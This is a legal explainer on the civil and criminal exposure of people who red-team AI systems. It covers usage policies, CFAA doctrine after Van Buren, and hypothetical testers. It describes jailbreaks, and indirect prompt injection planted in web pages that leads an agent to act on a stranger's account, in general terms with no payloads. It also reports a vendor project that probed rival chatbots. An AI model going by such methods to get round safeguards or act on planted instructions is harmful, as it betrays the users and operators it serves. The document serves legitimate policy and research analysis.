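# Legal exposure of researchers and crowdworkers who deliberately elicit prohibited AI content

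## Who deliberately elicits prohibited content, and which kinds of law apply

Red teaming means testing an AI system by deliberately trying to make it fail or produce forbidden output. Companies that build chatbots and image generators train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for weapon instructions, extremist propaganda or sexual images of children. The most direct way to test the refusals is to make such requests and try to get past them. Someone who does this for a wage, a degree or a bounty may break a contract, commit a crime, or do neither, depending on what the system produced, whose computer produced it, and who had agreed to the test.

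The term "red team" comes from computer security, where it means a group authorized to imitate an attacker against an organization's systems (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, 2024). Security teams agree beforehand on rules of engagement, which set out what the testers may touch. AI researchers adopted the term, but often not the formal agreements. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compared the two literatures and found that none of 99 papers on AI red teaming reported a pre-engagement stage, when a security team would normally settle its scope, though some of those teams may have had agreements that they didn't write up. In AI the term also covers outsiders who have nobody's consent, so a person who calls herself a red teamer may not be authorized.

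Most of these exercises center on elicitation, which means deliberately prompting a model to produce a particular kind of output, here a forbidden one. If the model refuses a plain request, the tester may try a jailbreak, an input that leads the model to produce what its safeguards should block. NIST (2025), the US standards body, classifies jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker is the system's main user and types into their own session.

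In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in a web page, document or email that the model will read while working for somebody else. NIST notes that applications built on language models do not keep data and instructions in separate channels, so a text that the model is supposed to summarize can redirect it. A chatbot may then give a bad answer, while an agent, a system that can send messages or make purchases on a user's behalf, may take an action in that user's name. Unlike a jailbreak, which stays inside the tester's own session, an injection can reach another person's, and this difference matters a good deal legally.

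### Why testers seek the forbidden output itself

Testers need to record more than whether a model agreed to help, because it can agree and then produce nonsense. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, written for the testing vendor Scale AI, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) advise scoring the request separately from the answer, then having experts judge whether what the model built is dangerous. To calculate violation rates, testers had to collect the models' answers to 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model (one whose files anybody can download) gave a violating answer 44% of the time, every closed frontier model less than 16%, and the best two less than 1%.

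A study that publishes only success rates can still generate a large volume of harmful text, which is then stored on someone's disk. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, ran 22,500 automated attacks on five open-weight models and had another model classify the replies.

Testers usually don't try to generate sexual images of children because the law gives them little choice. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, says in *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) that testers usually work with lawful substitutes, and acknowledges that the legal limits restrict what such tests can reveal. Mithani's *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) reports one substitute from the child-protection nonprofit Thorn, which suggests that if a model can draw a child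 and can draw a nude adult, it can combine the two.

That is a reasonable way to guess at a capability but a poor way to check a safeguard, because someone has to request the combination to find out whether a filter blocks it. Removing one ingredient from the training data may not stop a model from producing the combination either. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani that in preliminary results, a model could still produce a harmless composite, a child wearing glasses, after her team filtered out about 94% of the training images for one concept, such as children. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, said in the same article that red teamers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while offenders do not. The British government similarly argued, in a memorandum published by UK Parliament, that developers cannot tell when safeguards fail,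 or verify a fix, without continuous testing.

### Two meanings of "prohibited"

Content may be prohibited by law or by a company's usage policy, which sets out what people may do with the company's AI. The policy normally binds users through the terms of service they accept when they open an account. Longpre and colleagues observe that these policies generally forbid more than the law does.

Sexual role-play between fictional adults is an example of content that only a policy forbids, since it is generally lawful for an adult to write or read. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared five AI companies' terms from November 2025. They found specific bans on sexually explicit content at Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google, but none at OpenAI or xAI. Jailbreaking can also breach the terms, whatever the model produces. All five companies had clauses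 on platform abuse, and these often covered bypassing guardrails. Davidson and colleagues conclude that research on how easily guardrails break would be prohibited, "red-teaming or not".

Content that the law forbids but company policy allows is harder to find on a hosted service, which runs on the company's own computers, because all five companies ban illegal activity in general terms. Davidson and her co-authors found no clause specifically on non-consensual intimate images of adults at xAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek, but the general ban would still cover such images where they are illegal. A clearer example is a person who downloads a model whose license sets no limits on use and makes sexual images of children with it at home. The images are criminal, but making them breaks no company's rules. Making them on a hosted service would break both the law and the company's policy.

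A company can waive its own usage policy but not a criminal statute, so its permission only partly protects a tester. In November 2025, a speaker in the House of Lords warned, without exempting developers' own staff, that testers could face prosecution if they create illegal images during testing (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

The law, for its part, comes in several kinds, and a single prompt can engage more than one:

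- Contract law concerns what the tester agreed to.
- Computer misuse statutes, of which the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal one in the United States, concern access to a computer without authorization.
- Content laws concern the thing produced, and what the tester then does with it.
- Export controls concern who receives technical information, and in the United States they can apply even when the recipient is a foreign national in the same room.

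### Who gave permission

To judge a tester's legal position, it is more useful to ask who permitted the testing, and whether that person had the right to permit it, than to rely on job titles, which are a poor guide.

Employees test their company's system on the company's instructions. Invited testers are outsiders whom the company asks to test the system, often before release. In *Fit for Deployment?*, the law professor Effoduh describes working with security researchers, ethicists and engineers in the summer of 2023 on an assignment to make an advanced AI system fail. For that exercise, he had permission that most academics lack.

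An AI company (the client) hires a vendor, which passes instructions to crowdworkers, often in another country, and pays them by the task or the hour. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI has thousands of contractors helping to improve its models, though that figure includes far more than red teaming. Feffer and colleagues quote one well-known crowdworking exercise that told participants to "make the AI behave badly". They also found that sixteen of twenty human-run exercises did not restrict the testers' methods, so workers may be told what to elicit without being told what limits apply.

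The client does not always own the system being tested. *ChatGPT这些翻车回答，居然是Meta找外包干的*, published in July 2026 by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, retells a WIRED investigation into a secret Meta project code-named "Cannes". It reports that workers at Covalen, a Dublin vendor, opened accounts posing as teenagers and sent disturbing prompts to three rival products, ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI. One leaked file held 3,748 prompts, at least 239 of them on sexual themes involving minors. OpenAI and Google said they had not known about the testing. The workers were following the client's instructions without permission from the companies whose systems they tested, and one recalled colleagues asking whether they would get into trouble for it.

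Independent researchers choose their own targets and usually have no permission, which they may not get even if they ask. Feffer and colleagues emailed major companies for permission to attack their models and got no reply. They built their main experiment on open-weight models instead, but found that the terms of some of those also forbid such tests. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, assessed seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside research.

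### Liability, and the ways out of it

In a civil case, one private party sues another, for example for breach of contract. The claimant must show that its case is more likely true than not, and if it succeeds, the court can order the other side to pay money or stop the conduct. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the penalty can be prison. Some statutes, including the CFAA, allow both kinds of case.

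A crime normally has two parts, a forbidden act and a state of mind. The act might be creating an image, possessing it, sending it to someone or accessing a computer, and one test run can include several of these. The state of mind might be intention, knowledge or recklessness (seeing a risk and taking it anyway), though some offenses require none for part of what the prosecution must prove. Breach of contract usually requires no particular state of mind, so users can break terms they never read.

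Intent is different from motive. A tester who wants to close a loophole and an offender who wants an illegal image both intend to produce the image. Unless the statute makes purpose relevant, a good motive may persuade a prosecutor to drop the case or a judge to be lenient, but the tester is still guilty. In a New York Times essay excerpted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, Pfefferkorn argues that current law does not correctly distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users. A tester who produces an illegal image by accident lacks this intent. However, Tech Coalition warns that lawful tests can unexpectedly produce such images, which companies must then report.

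Some testers need no special protection because the law does not cover what they do. In 2024, AI researchers asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from Section 1201, which prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. They did not get it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* reports that this was partly because the Office believed jailbreak prompts alone do not violate Section 1201. A researcher who only types prompts therefore does not need the exemption, but one who breaks encryption, for example to study an AI system for bias, probably does and still lacks it.

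Where a prohibition does reach the conduct, a tester may escape it in one of the following ways, and they are not equally safe.

Mithani reports that some states, Arkansas for example, exempt adversarial testing from their laws on possessing child sexual abuse material. A person whose testing stays within the terms of the exemption does not commit the state offense. The exemption has no effect on federal law, which is stricter.

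An affirmative defense leaves the offense in place but gives the accused an answer to the charge. The accused must usually produce evidence for the defense and often must prove it. Police may still investigate, and prosecutors may still bring charges. The UK's technology testing defence of 2026 is an affirmative defense. The government's memorandum, published by UK Parliament, describes a power to make regulations that provide defenses for authorized persons, so testers without authorization would gain no protection.

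Prosecutorial discretion offers still weaker protection, because the conduct remains a crime that the prosecutor chooses not to charge. In 2022 the US Department of Justice adopted a policy against charging good-faith security research under the CFAA, which roughly means testing done to find and fix flaws in a way designed to avoid harm. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that the government can rescind such a policy at any time. The policy also does not stop companies from bringing civil claims or state prosecutors from applying state law.

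### Four test cases

Four invented testers show how these distinctions work in practice.

The academic works at an American university and has an ordinary account with a hosted chatbot, whose terms she accepted when she signed up. Without asking the company, she jailbreaks the chatbot to obtain weapon instructions. She then publishes a paper that reports the share of her attempts that succeeded but omits the instructions.

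An American AI company hires a vendor to test its image generator. The vendor pays the crowdworker, who lives abroad, by the task to make the generator produce illegal sexual images. He has never dealt with the AI company directly. His written instructions tell him which images to aim for, and he saves each result to show he did the work.

A bug bounty hunter looks for security flaws, hoping companies will pay him for reporting them. He plants text on a web page where an AI agent is likely to read it. An agent working for a stranger follows the text and takes an action on the stranger's account, though the stranger never agreed to any of this.

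A student downloads an open-weight model and runs it on her own computer, so she needs no account and no company monitors her use. For a course project, she tries to make the model produce several categories of prohibited content, and the outputs stay on her hard drive.

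## Terms of service and what a company can do about a breach

When the academic opened her chatbot account, she accepted terms of service that also bound her to the company's usage policy. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) are a contract that requires users to comply with its usage policies, while Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) include the policy in the contract itself. Either way, anyone who breaks the policy also breaks the contract.

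American courts usually enforce terms that a person accepted by ticking a box, even if she never read them. They are less willing to enforce terms that were only available through a link. xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, now operates as SpaceXSI. Under its *Terms of Service* (2026), a person agrees by using the platform, in some cases without logging in. A tester who never logged in could argue that she never agreed to the terms.

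Which contract applies depends on the product. OpenAI has separate terms for businesses and developers, and for people living in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. SpaceXSI's terms cover Grok on its own site, but X's terms cover it on X. Davidson and colleagues had the most trouble with Google, whose rules they found scattered over several documents.

### What the current terms forbid

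OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, have the bluntest wording. They prohibit using its services for "unsolicited safety testing" or for "circumventing our safeguards". They don't define "unsolicited safety testing", which could cover a researcher who only types plain requests and counts the refusals. OpenAI allows "model evaluation and benchmarking", but in a passage about training rival models, so this probably doesn't lift the ban. It may also grant specific partners exceptions case by case, each only for the approved use. OpenAI's *Services Agreement* similarly prohibits developers who reach the models through their own software from bypassing "safety mitigations".

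Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users from intentionally bypassing guardrails, for example by jailbreaking or prompt injection, "without prior authorization from Anthropic". ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, dates the current version to November 12, 2026. Specialists in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for access with adjusted safeguards, but this access does not clearly permit them to attack the safeguards that remain. Anthropic also forbids using its products to bypass other platforms' guardrails. A researcher who has Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, write jailbreaks for a rival's model may therefore break two contracts.

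Google's general terms ban jailbreaking and adversarial prompting "except as part of our safety and bug testing programs" (ConductAtlas, *Prohibited Conduct and Abuse Policy*, captured July 2026). Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) lets the company make exceptions at its discretion for scientific work or where the public benefit is large, so researchers have no right to one.

SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) bans jailbreaking and adversarial prompting by name. It allows people to circumvent safeguards only if they belong to an official red team or have the company's "official written consent". An earlier version, xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, required only the company's "official blessing". CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* reports that X's 2026 terms, which apply to Grok on X, count jailbreaking as misuse, and that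 the 2024 terms did not mention jailbreaking.

In its May 2026 terms for the Llama API (which connects developers' software to the model), as recorded by ConductAtlas, Meta reserves the right to sue over efforts to "abuse, interfere, or engage with our Services in unauthorized ways". It can sue in the user's home country, so it can also pursue researchers abroad. The image generator Midjourney's 2023 terms, quoted by Longpre and colleagues, warned users who knowingly infringed copyright and cost the company money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

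Testers can also break rules unrelated to safeguards. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid automated access except through a developer key or with explicit permission, so the academic could breach them by running a script from an ordinary account, even if the prompts were harmless. The same terms forbid using the service for conduct that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it to "reputational harms". Read literally, this clause could cover the research behind a critical paper, although a court might well read it more narrowly.

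### From refusal to lawsuit

The mildest response is a refusal by the model or a filter around it. Anthropic notes that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. But failed attempts can still count against a user. Google says in its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on enforcement, that it uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for attempts to circumvent its protections.

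Anthropic may warn a user or slow down her access before suspending her, but it doesn't promise to follow that order. Google notifies users of confirmed violations, and if they repeat them, it may restrict their use of its AI products or of their whole Google account. For someone who keeps her email and files in that account, restricting it would be a far heavier penalty than losing a chatbot.

A company can suspend a user without going to court and with very little proof. Anthropic may suspend a user without notice if it believes she has breached its terms, and she gets no refund if it terminates her access for a violation. SpaceXSI may suspend users at its sole discretion, though in Europe it promises to act only on a reasonable and valid basis, which includes a breach of its policy. Google's terms, as excerpted by ConductAtlas, require a material or repeated breach, or a reasonable belief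 that the conduct causes harm or liability. A single failed jailbreak might not meet that standard, but a study with thousands of prompts probably would.

A company can also send the tester a letter withdrawing permission to use any of its services and demanding that she stop. Researchers who study social media platforms have reported receiving such cease-and-desist letters, according to Longpre and colleagues. The letter is not a court order, but once she has received it, she can hardly claim to have misunderstood the rules. It may also affect whether further access counts as computer misuse.

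Finally, the company can sue for breach of contract. It would have to show that a contract existed, that it had kept its own side, that the tester broke a term, and that the breach caused it a loss. It can usually prove the breach from its logs, but the loss is harder to show.

Damages for breach of contract aim to put the company where it would have been if the academic had kept her promises. She has paid for her subscription, and her prompts used little computing power. The company might claim for staff time spent investigating her, or for customers who left after reading her paper. It would need a credible figure for each, and would have to show that the customers left because of her breach rather than the flaw she revealed. If it could prove no loss, it might win only a token sum, which would not cover its legal fees.

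Under Anthropic's terms, the user agrees that damages for breaking the rules on use would be hard to determine and that any breach would cause irreparable harm. She also gives up her right to oppose an injunction, a court order to stop, or to demand proof of actual damage. American courts generally decide for themselves whether harm is irreparable, so the clause may not be enough to secure an injunction. If a court did grant one, an academic who carried on testing could be in contempt of court.

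### Indemnity, arbitration and legal fees

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. Suppose a tester makes a chatbot produce a defamatory statement about a real person, who then sues the company. Under an indemnity, the company could pass its costs on to the tester, and it would have a definite bill to show for them. The consumer terms of three companies differ on this and on how disputes are decided:

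| | OpenAI | Anthropic | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must indemnify the company | Businesses and organizations | Every user | Every user, except consumers in Europe |
| Where disputes go | Private arbitration, unless the user opts out within 30 days | Courts in San Francisco | Courts in two Texas counties (Ireland for Europe) |
| The company's legal fees | Not sought in arbitration unless the user's claim is frivolous | Covered by the indemnity | Covered by the indemnity |

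An academic who signs up with OpenAI as an individual doesn't agree to indemnify the company, but her university would if it opened the account. Anthropic's indemnity covers losses from an "alleged breach" as well as a real one, and isn't expressly limited to claims by third parties. A court might still limit it to those claims, which would stop Anthropic from using it to recover the cost of suing its own customer.

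In arbitration, a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge or jury. OpenAI's clause exempts injunctions against unauthorized use or abuse of its services, so the company can still go to court to stop a tester. SpaceXSI uses arbitration only if its choice of courts is unenforceable. In that case, each side normally pays its own lawyers, and the arbitrator cannot grant an injunction.

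All three companies cap their liability to a user, generally at $100 or the fees she recently paid, whichever is greater, but they don't cap her liability to them. A researcher without a legal department has good reason to fear a lawsuit, even if the company would struggle to prove a loss.

OpenAI also indemnifies API customers against claims that the model's output infringes intellectual property. Under OpenAI's *Service Terms*, this protection lapses if the customer disabled or ignored the relevant safety features. Testers who work on those features are therefore likely to lose it.

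### How companies enforced their terms in 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared seven developers in early 2024: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. For each company's main system, they recorded what access outsiders had, including any special program for researchers, and whether the company offered a bug bounty or legal protection. They also recorded whether it disclosed how it enforced its policy, gave users any reason for enforcement, and let them appeal.

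Only Google and Inflection gave users any form of justification. The researchers found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. They knew of four companies that had suspended accounts during public interest research (OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney), Midjourney most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the anonymity of the people suspended, so outsiders cannot check what those people had done or how the companies explained the suspensions.

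The comparison describes only one case. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Reid Southen, an artist, reported that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account used for the work, without warning or justification. The lost subscriptions soon added up to hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. Southen co-wrote the comparison, so its description of the case is first-hand but not independent.

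The paper also describes chilling effects, in which researchers delay, narrow or abandon work because they fear the consequences. Some researchers waited to see what happened to the first people to try a method, then copied what had proved safe. Others had reason to choose less sensitive subjects, such as text instead of images, or shared their findings only with close contacts. Researchers also had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into the company's access programs.

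These observations come from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, not from a survey with a defined sample. The authors call the sample imperfect because it leaves out people who chose not to do safety research, lacked access or stayed away for fear of liability. It therefore cannot show how often companies suspend researchers, and it may understate the deterrent effect because the people most deterred are missing.

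Appeals processes have since become more common. Google now puts an appeal link in its restriction notices, and Anthropic's terms refer suspended users to an appeals process. SpaceXSI, which was not in the 2024 comparison, accepts appeals by email. However, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXSI describe the appeal as a way to correct an error. A researcher who did jailbreak the model has no error to cite, so she would have to ask for an exception.

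### How far permission protects the tester

The student has no account to lose, because she runs an open-weight model on her own computer. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues gave this as a reason Meta's Llama models were popular with red teamers. But a downloaded model usually comes with a license, and some licenses forbid attacks on the model.

Suppose she chose Grok 2. xAI licensed it for non-commercial and research purposes, and made compliance with its acceptable use policy a condition of commercial use only. Her course project would probably fall within the research permission, including the jailbreaks. If she later sold the same tests to a client, she would need to follow the policy, including its rule on respecting guardrails. xAI can also revoke the license. She would still have the files, but if she kept using them, xAI could claim that she was infringing its copyright or breaking the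 license. xAI is unlikely to find out, though, while the outputs stay on her hard drive.

Publishing would make a researcher easier to find, and some licenses penalize certain uses of the results. Under the Llama 2 license, a user whose outputs became part of an intellectual property lawsuit would lose the right to use the model. Someone who tested Llama 2 for copied text and then used the results in court would risk losing that right, even if the license allowed the tests.

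The academic needs permission from the company that hosts the chatbot before she runs her test. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic had policies protecting good-faith security research, but Longpre and colleagues found that both companies reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith. The policies covered traditional security flaws, such as unauthorized access to accounts. Even if one had covered jailbreaks, the academic would have learned whether it protected her only after the test, and perhaps after her paper had embarrassed the company judging her. California law, which governs Anthropic's current consumer terms, generally requires a company to use such discretion honestly, but she would have to fight the company in court to rely on that rule.

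Cohere, by contrast, allowed "intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks" in 2024 if researchers disclosed their findings appropriately, though it made no explicit legal promise. Researchers could read this policy before they began. Written authorization for a particular project is safer, since a tester who stays within its scope does not breach the terms it waives. It may be hard to get, as Feffer and colleagues found when major companies didn't answer their emails.

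SpaceXSI excludes statements by its employees from the contract, so informal encouragement from one of its engineers would probably not help a researcher. She also cannot safely rely on the fact that other people jailbreak the same model without trouble. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, but both OpenAI and Anthropic state in their terms that failing to enforce a rule does not waive their right to enforce it later.

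Even full written permission waives only the company's own claims. If the bug bounty hunter never opened an account with the company that makes the agent, he may have no contract with it to breach. If he did, the company could authorize his test and promise not to sue. But it could not consent for the stranger whose account the agent acted on, and that person could still bring a claim for any harm. The company also cannot waive the rights of someone whose likeness appears in a generated image.

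A company's promise not to sue does not affect criminal liability, and the company may itself alert the authorities. Anthropic reserves the right to share users' inputs and outputs with law enforcement. If OpenAI or SpaceXSI finds what looks like a sexual image of a child, it notifies the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports.

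## Whether getting round a model's safeguards is computer misuse

A tester who breaks a company's terms can lose her account and perhaps some money. If her jailbreak is also computer misuse, she could face prosecution, and the company would have another ground for suing her. In the United States, this depends mainly on the CFAA, a 1980s federal statute aimed at people who break into computers. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) calls its application to attacks on AI a significant open question. Companies have since taken the question to court, but they settled or dropped their cases before a judge answered it.

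### What the CFAA forbids

The access offense, section 1030(a)(2)(C), applies to anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding her authorization. An outsider who uses a stolen password acts without authorization, while an employee who may open one database but gets into another exceeds hers. The computer must be "protected", but courts apply that term to practically anything connected to the internet, according to *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, a 2024 legal analysis by Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar. Reading the information probably counts as obtaining it, even if nobody copies it. They add that good intentions don't help a tester who had no authorization, because she still meant to get in.

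Section 1030(a)(5) concerns damage, which the CFAA defines broadly enough to cover both corrupting data or software and making a system harder to use. It contains three offenses:

- Under (A), a person knowingly sends a program, information, code or command, and by doing so intentionally causes damage without authorization. Account holders can commit this offense too.
- Under (B), she intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and recklessly damages it.
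- Under (C), she intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and causes both damage and loss, even if she was not reckless.

Merely exceeding one's authorization is not enough for (B) or (C), so neither is much of a threat to someone with a valid account.

A first access offense is normally a misdemeanor, punishable by up to a year in prison. It becomes a felony, punishable by up to five years, if the person acted for private financial gain or to further another crime, or if the information was worth more than $5,000. The bounty hunter is at greater risk of a felony charge than the academic, because a prosecutor could call the hoped-for reward private financial gain. The Justice Department's 2022 policy against charging good-faith researchers makes federal charges against either less likely.

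Anyone who suffers damage or loss can also sue, but usually needs to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Loss includes the cost of responding to the offense, assessing the damage and restoring the system. The Supreme Court has said that loss concerns technological harm, and *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* notes that some courts have used the remark to block civil claims. A company could not count embarrassment over the academic's paper as a loss. It might try to count its engineers' time, which would soon add up to $5,000, but a court may not accept that if the engineers found nothing broken.

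### *Van Buren* and its gates

Before 2021, appeals courts disagreed about whether people who were allowed to use a computer committed computer misuse if they used it in a forbidden way. Some courts held that breaking a contractual rule was enough, while others required the user to get past a technical barrier. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) examined what this disagreement meant for people who attack machine learning systems to study them.

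The Supreme Court took up the disagreement in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police officer in Georgia, looked up a license plate in a police database for money. His login was valid, but his department forbade personal use. The request was part of an FBI sting, and a jury convicted him under the CFAA. In 2021 the Court reversed the conviction 6–3. It held that a person exceeds authorized access only by obtaining information from areas of the computer that are off limits to that person, such as particular files, folders or databases. Under this "gates-up-or-down" inquiry, as the Court called it, someone who is allowed into an area does not violate the CFAA by entering it for a bad reason.

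In a footnote, the Court declined to decide whether only technical limits count as a gate, or limits in contracts and policies as well. For this reason, the American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* describes the disagreement between the courts as not completely resolved. A rule against asking a chatbot for weapon instructions limits what a user may do with a service she is allowed to access, so after *Van Buren* it would be very hard to base a CFAA case on that rule alone. A rule against opening another account after a ban is different, because it concerns whether she may access the service at all.

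In *Sandvig v. Barr* (earlier *Sandvig v. Sessions*), academics wanted to test employment websites for race and sex discrimination by submitting false information. The sites' terms forbade this, and the academics feared prosecution. In 2020 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia decided that breaking such terms was not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), and it dismissed the case because the academics had nothing to fear. Its reasoning would help crowdworkers who pose as teenagers to test a rival's chatbot, as workers on Meta's "Cannes" project reportedly did. But other courts need not follow the decision, because it came from a trial court.

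*Facebook v. Power Ventures* reached the opposite result on different facts. Power ran a site that gathered people's social media accounts in one place, and it entered Facebook with its users' permission. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's internet address, but Power switched addresses and continued. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a breach of terms alone does not violate the CFAA, but that Power acted without authorization after it received the letter. The Daily Signal reports that the law professor Orin Kerr and others consider the line between terms of use and such letters "thin" if not "nonexistent".

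### Is a safety filter a gate?

Ido Kilovaty, a law professor at the University of Arkansas, has made the fullest argument that jailbreaking is hacking. He calls it prompt injection, a term that legal writers often use for jailbreaks as well as for planted instructions. Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Under *Van Buren*, authorization depends on whether a technological gate keeps the user out of part of a system.
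2. Every generative AI system has code that separates permitted content from forbidden content, and this code is a gate.
3. A user who knowingly bypasses the code therefore gains access that the developer did not authorize.
4. The content she gets is information obtained from a protected computer, whether the system had stored it or wrote it on the spot.
5. Designing a prompt to get past the restrictions is an intentional act.

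The fifth step is the easiest to accept, at least for testers who keep records of what they were trying to do. An ordinary user may get past a safeguard by accident, but someone who adds a carefully optimized string of symbols to a request does so deliberately.

Most of the disagreement is about the second step. A hosted chatbot typically has several layers. As Albert and colleagues describe it, a filter screens the user's prompt, and the application then adds hidden instructions called a system prompt. The model answers, and another filter checks the answer. The developer has also trained the model to refuse some requests. The filters are a little like gates because they stop things from passing, but they check what the user typed, not who she is, as a password check would. If the filter blocks her request for weapon instructions, she can still ask the same model for a recipe, so it is hard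 to say which part of the computer she was shut out of.

Kilovaty cites Kerr's view that code matters only if it is a "real barrier" and not a "speed bump", and admits that the distinction is hard to apply to generative AI. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, think it "a stretch" to call a jailbreak hacking, because the user has only asked questions that the AI will answer even though its maker didn't want it to. They also point out that the safeguards are brittle, since putting a request in the past tense or customizing a model with the developer's own tools can be enough to get round them.

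Kilovaty also relies on an analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a box meant for something like a name, and the database runs them and may reveal other people's records. Kerr (2016), in *Norms of Computer Trespass*, considers this unauthorized and illegal, and Kilovaty sees prompt injection as the same kind of manipulation. The analogy is weaker for jailbreaking, because a chat box is meant for requests in ordinary language, so a jailbreaker uses it for its intended purpose, though not for an approved request. The bounty hunter's attack is a closer match, because he puts a command where the system expects material to read.

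Albert and colleagues are more cautious, finding a reasonable but not definitive case that prompt injection violates the CFAA. They consider the answer clear for someone with no right to use the system at all, who is liable if she gets in and retrieves anything. For someone with an account, they ask what the "areas" of a language model are, and find support in *Van Buren* for two readings. In some passages the Court writes of *entering* an off-limits area. On that reading a jailbreaker is probably safe, since she never leaves the prompt box. They compare her to a thief who speaks through a closed door and tricks the person inside into revealing a secret. Elsewhere the Court writes of *obtaining* information located in an off-limits area, which she might do without entering it. On that reading she could be liable if a filter is enough to put information off limits.

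The narrower reading seems better for an ordinary jailbreak, because the Court was worried about turning everyday breaches of computer rules into crimes, and chatbots refuse requests every day. Even Kilovaty (2025), in *Hacking Generative AI*, doesn't want to prosecute everyone his argument covers. He proposes ways to separate out serious manipulation, so that prosecutors would pursue only a limited set of harmful and dangerous cases. The academic would then depend on the judgment of a prosecutor, who might not be lenient about weapon instructions.

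The student has less to worry about, because she runs the model on her own computer and the developer has given her a full copy. Henderson and Lemley argue that even someone who removes a downloaded model's safeguards has not hacked anything.

### Is generated text "information obtained"?

Kilovaty says it makes little difference whether the information was already stored. An academic facing a charge could reply by citing the CFAA's definition of exceeding authorized access, which is using one's access to obtain or alter information "in the computer" that one is not entitled to obtain or alter. When a chatbot composes weapon instructions in response to a prompt, those instructions may not have been in the computer in any ordinary sense until the academic asked for them. A prosecutor could answer that the model had learned the facts in training, so they were in its files in some form all along.

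The reply is weaker if she extracts private training data that the model has memorized, or the system prompt, which is a real text that the company keeps from users. It also doesn't help someone who had no authorization, because the definition covers only people who exceed the authorization they have.

### Is a misled model damaged?

Getting round a model's safeguards is probably not computer misuse if the tester only gets an answer she shouldn't have. Courts generally distinguish damage from the disclosure of information, even confidential information. After a typical jailbreak, the model's files are unchanged and the next user gets the same chatbot. Albert and colleagues therefore consider a claim under (a)(5)(A) unlikely to succeed against someone who only retrieves information.

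A tester can still cause damage by overloading a service. In *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union*, a union organized so many calls and emails to a building company that the company had trouble sending and receiving its own. In 2011 the Sixth Circuit held that a transmission causes damage if it reduces the owner's ability to use its data or systems. A study that sends thousands of automated prompts to a hosted service might slow it down for other users, but the tester would be guilty under (A) only if she intended the damage. The *Pulte* court rejected the claims that required access without authorization, because the company had not adequately alleged that the union lacked permission to contact it.

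Some attacks have effects that outlast the session. An injection may corrupt an assistant's saved memory or disable the assistant, and text planted in training data may change a model's answers to all users. Albert and colleagues think these effects could well count as damage, especially if they reach other users. But models develop behavior that nobody planned, so a company might struggle to prove that a particular prompt was the cause.

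A tester might also invoke the First Amendment, since her "command" is an English sentence. In 2008 Boston's transit authority tried to use (a)(5)(A) against MIT students who planned a conference talk on how to ride the subway for free. The judge doubted that a talk was the kind of "transmission" Congress meant, but the case settled without a written opinion on the point. A prosecutor would answer that a prompt makes a machine do something, as computer code does, and courts allow more regulation of code than of ordinary speech.

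### Prompting as hacking in court

In February 2024, OpenAI told a federal court in New York that the New York Times had "hacked" ChatGPT by using deceptive prompts that violated its terms. The newspaper had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and had shown ChatGPT reproducing passages from its articles. The Times replied that it had only used the product to look for evidence. OpenAI made the allegation in a motion to dismiss parts of the lawsuit, not in a CFAA claim of its own. In 2025 the judge let the main copyright claims go ahead without deciding whether the Times had hacked ChatGPT. The episode therefore sets no precedent on that question, but it shows that a company that dislikes a tester's findings may describe the testing as hacking.

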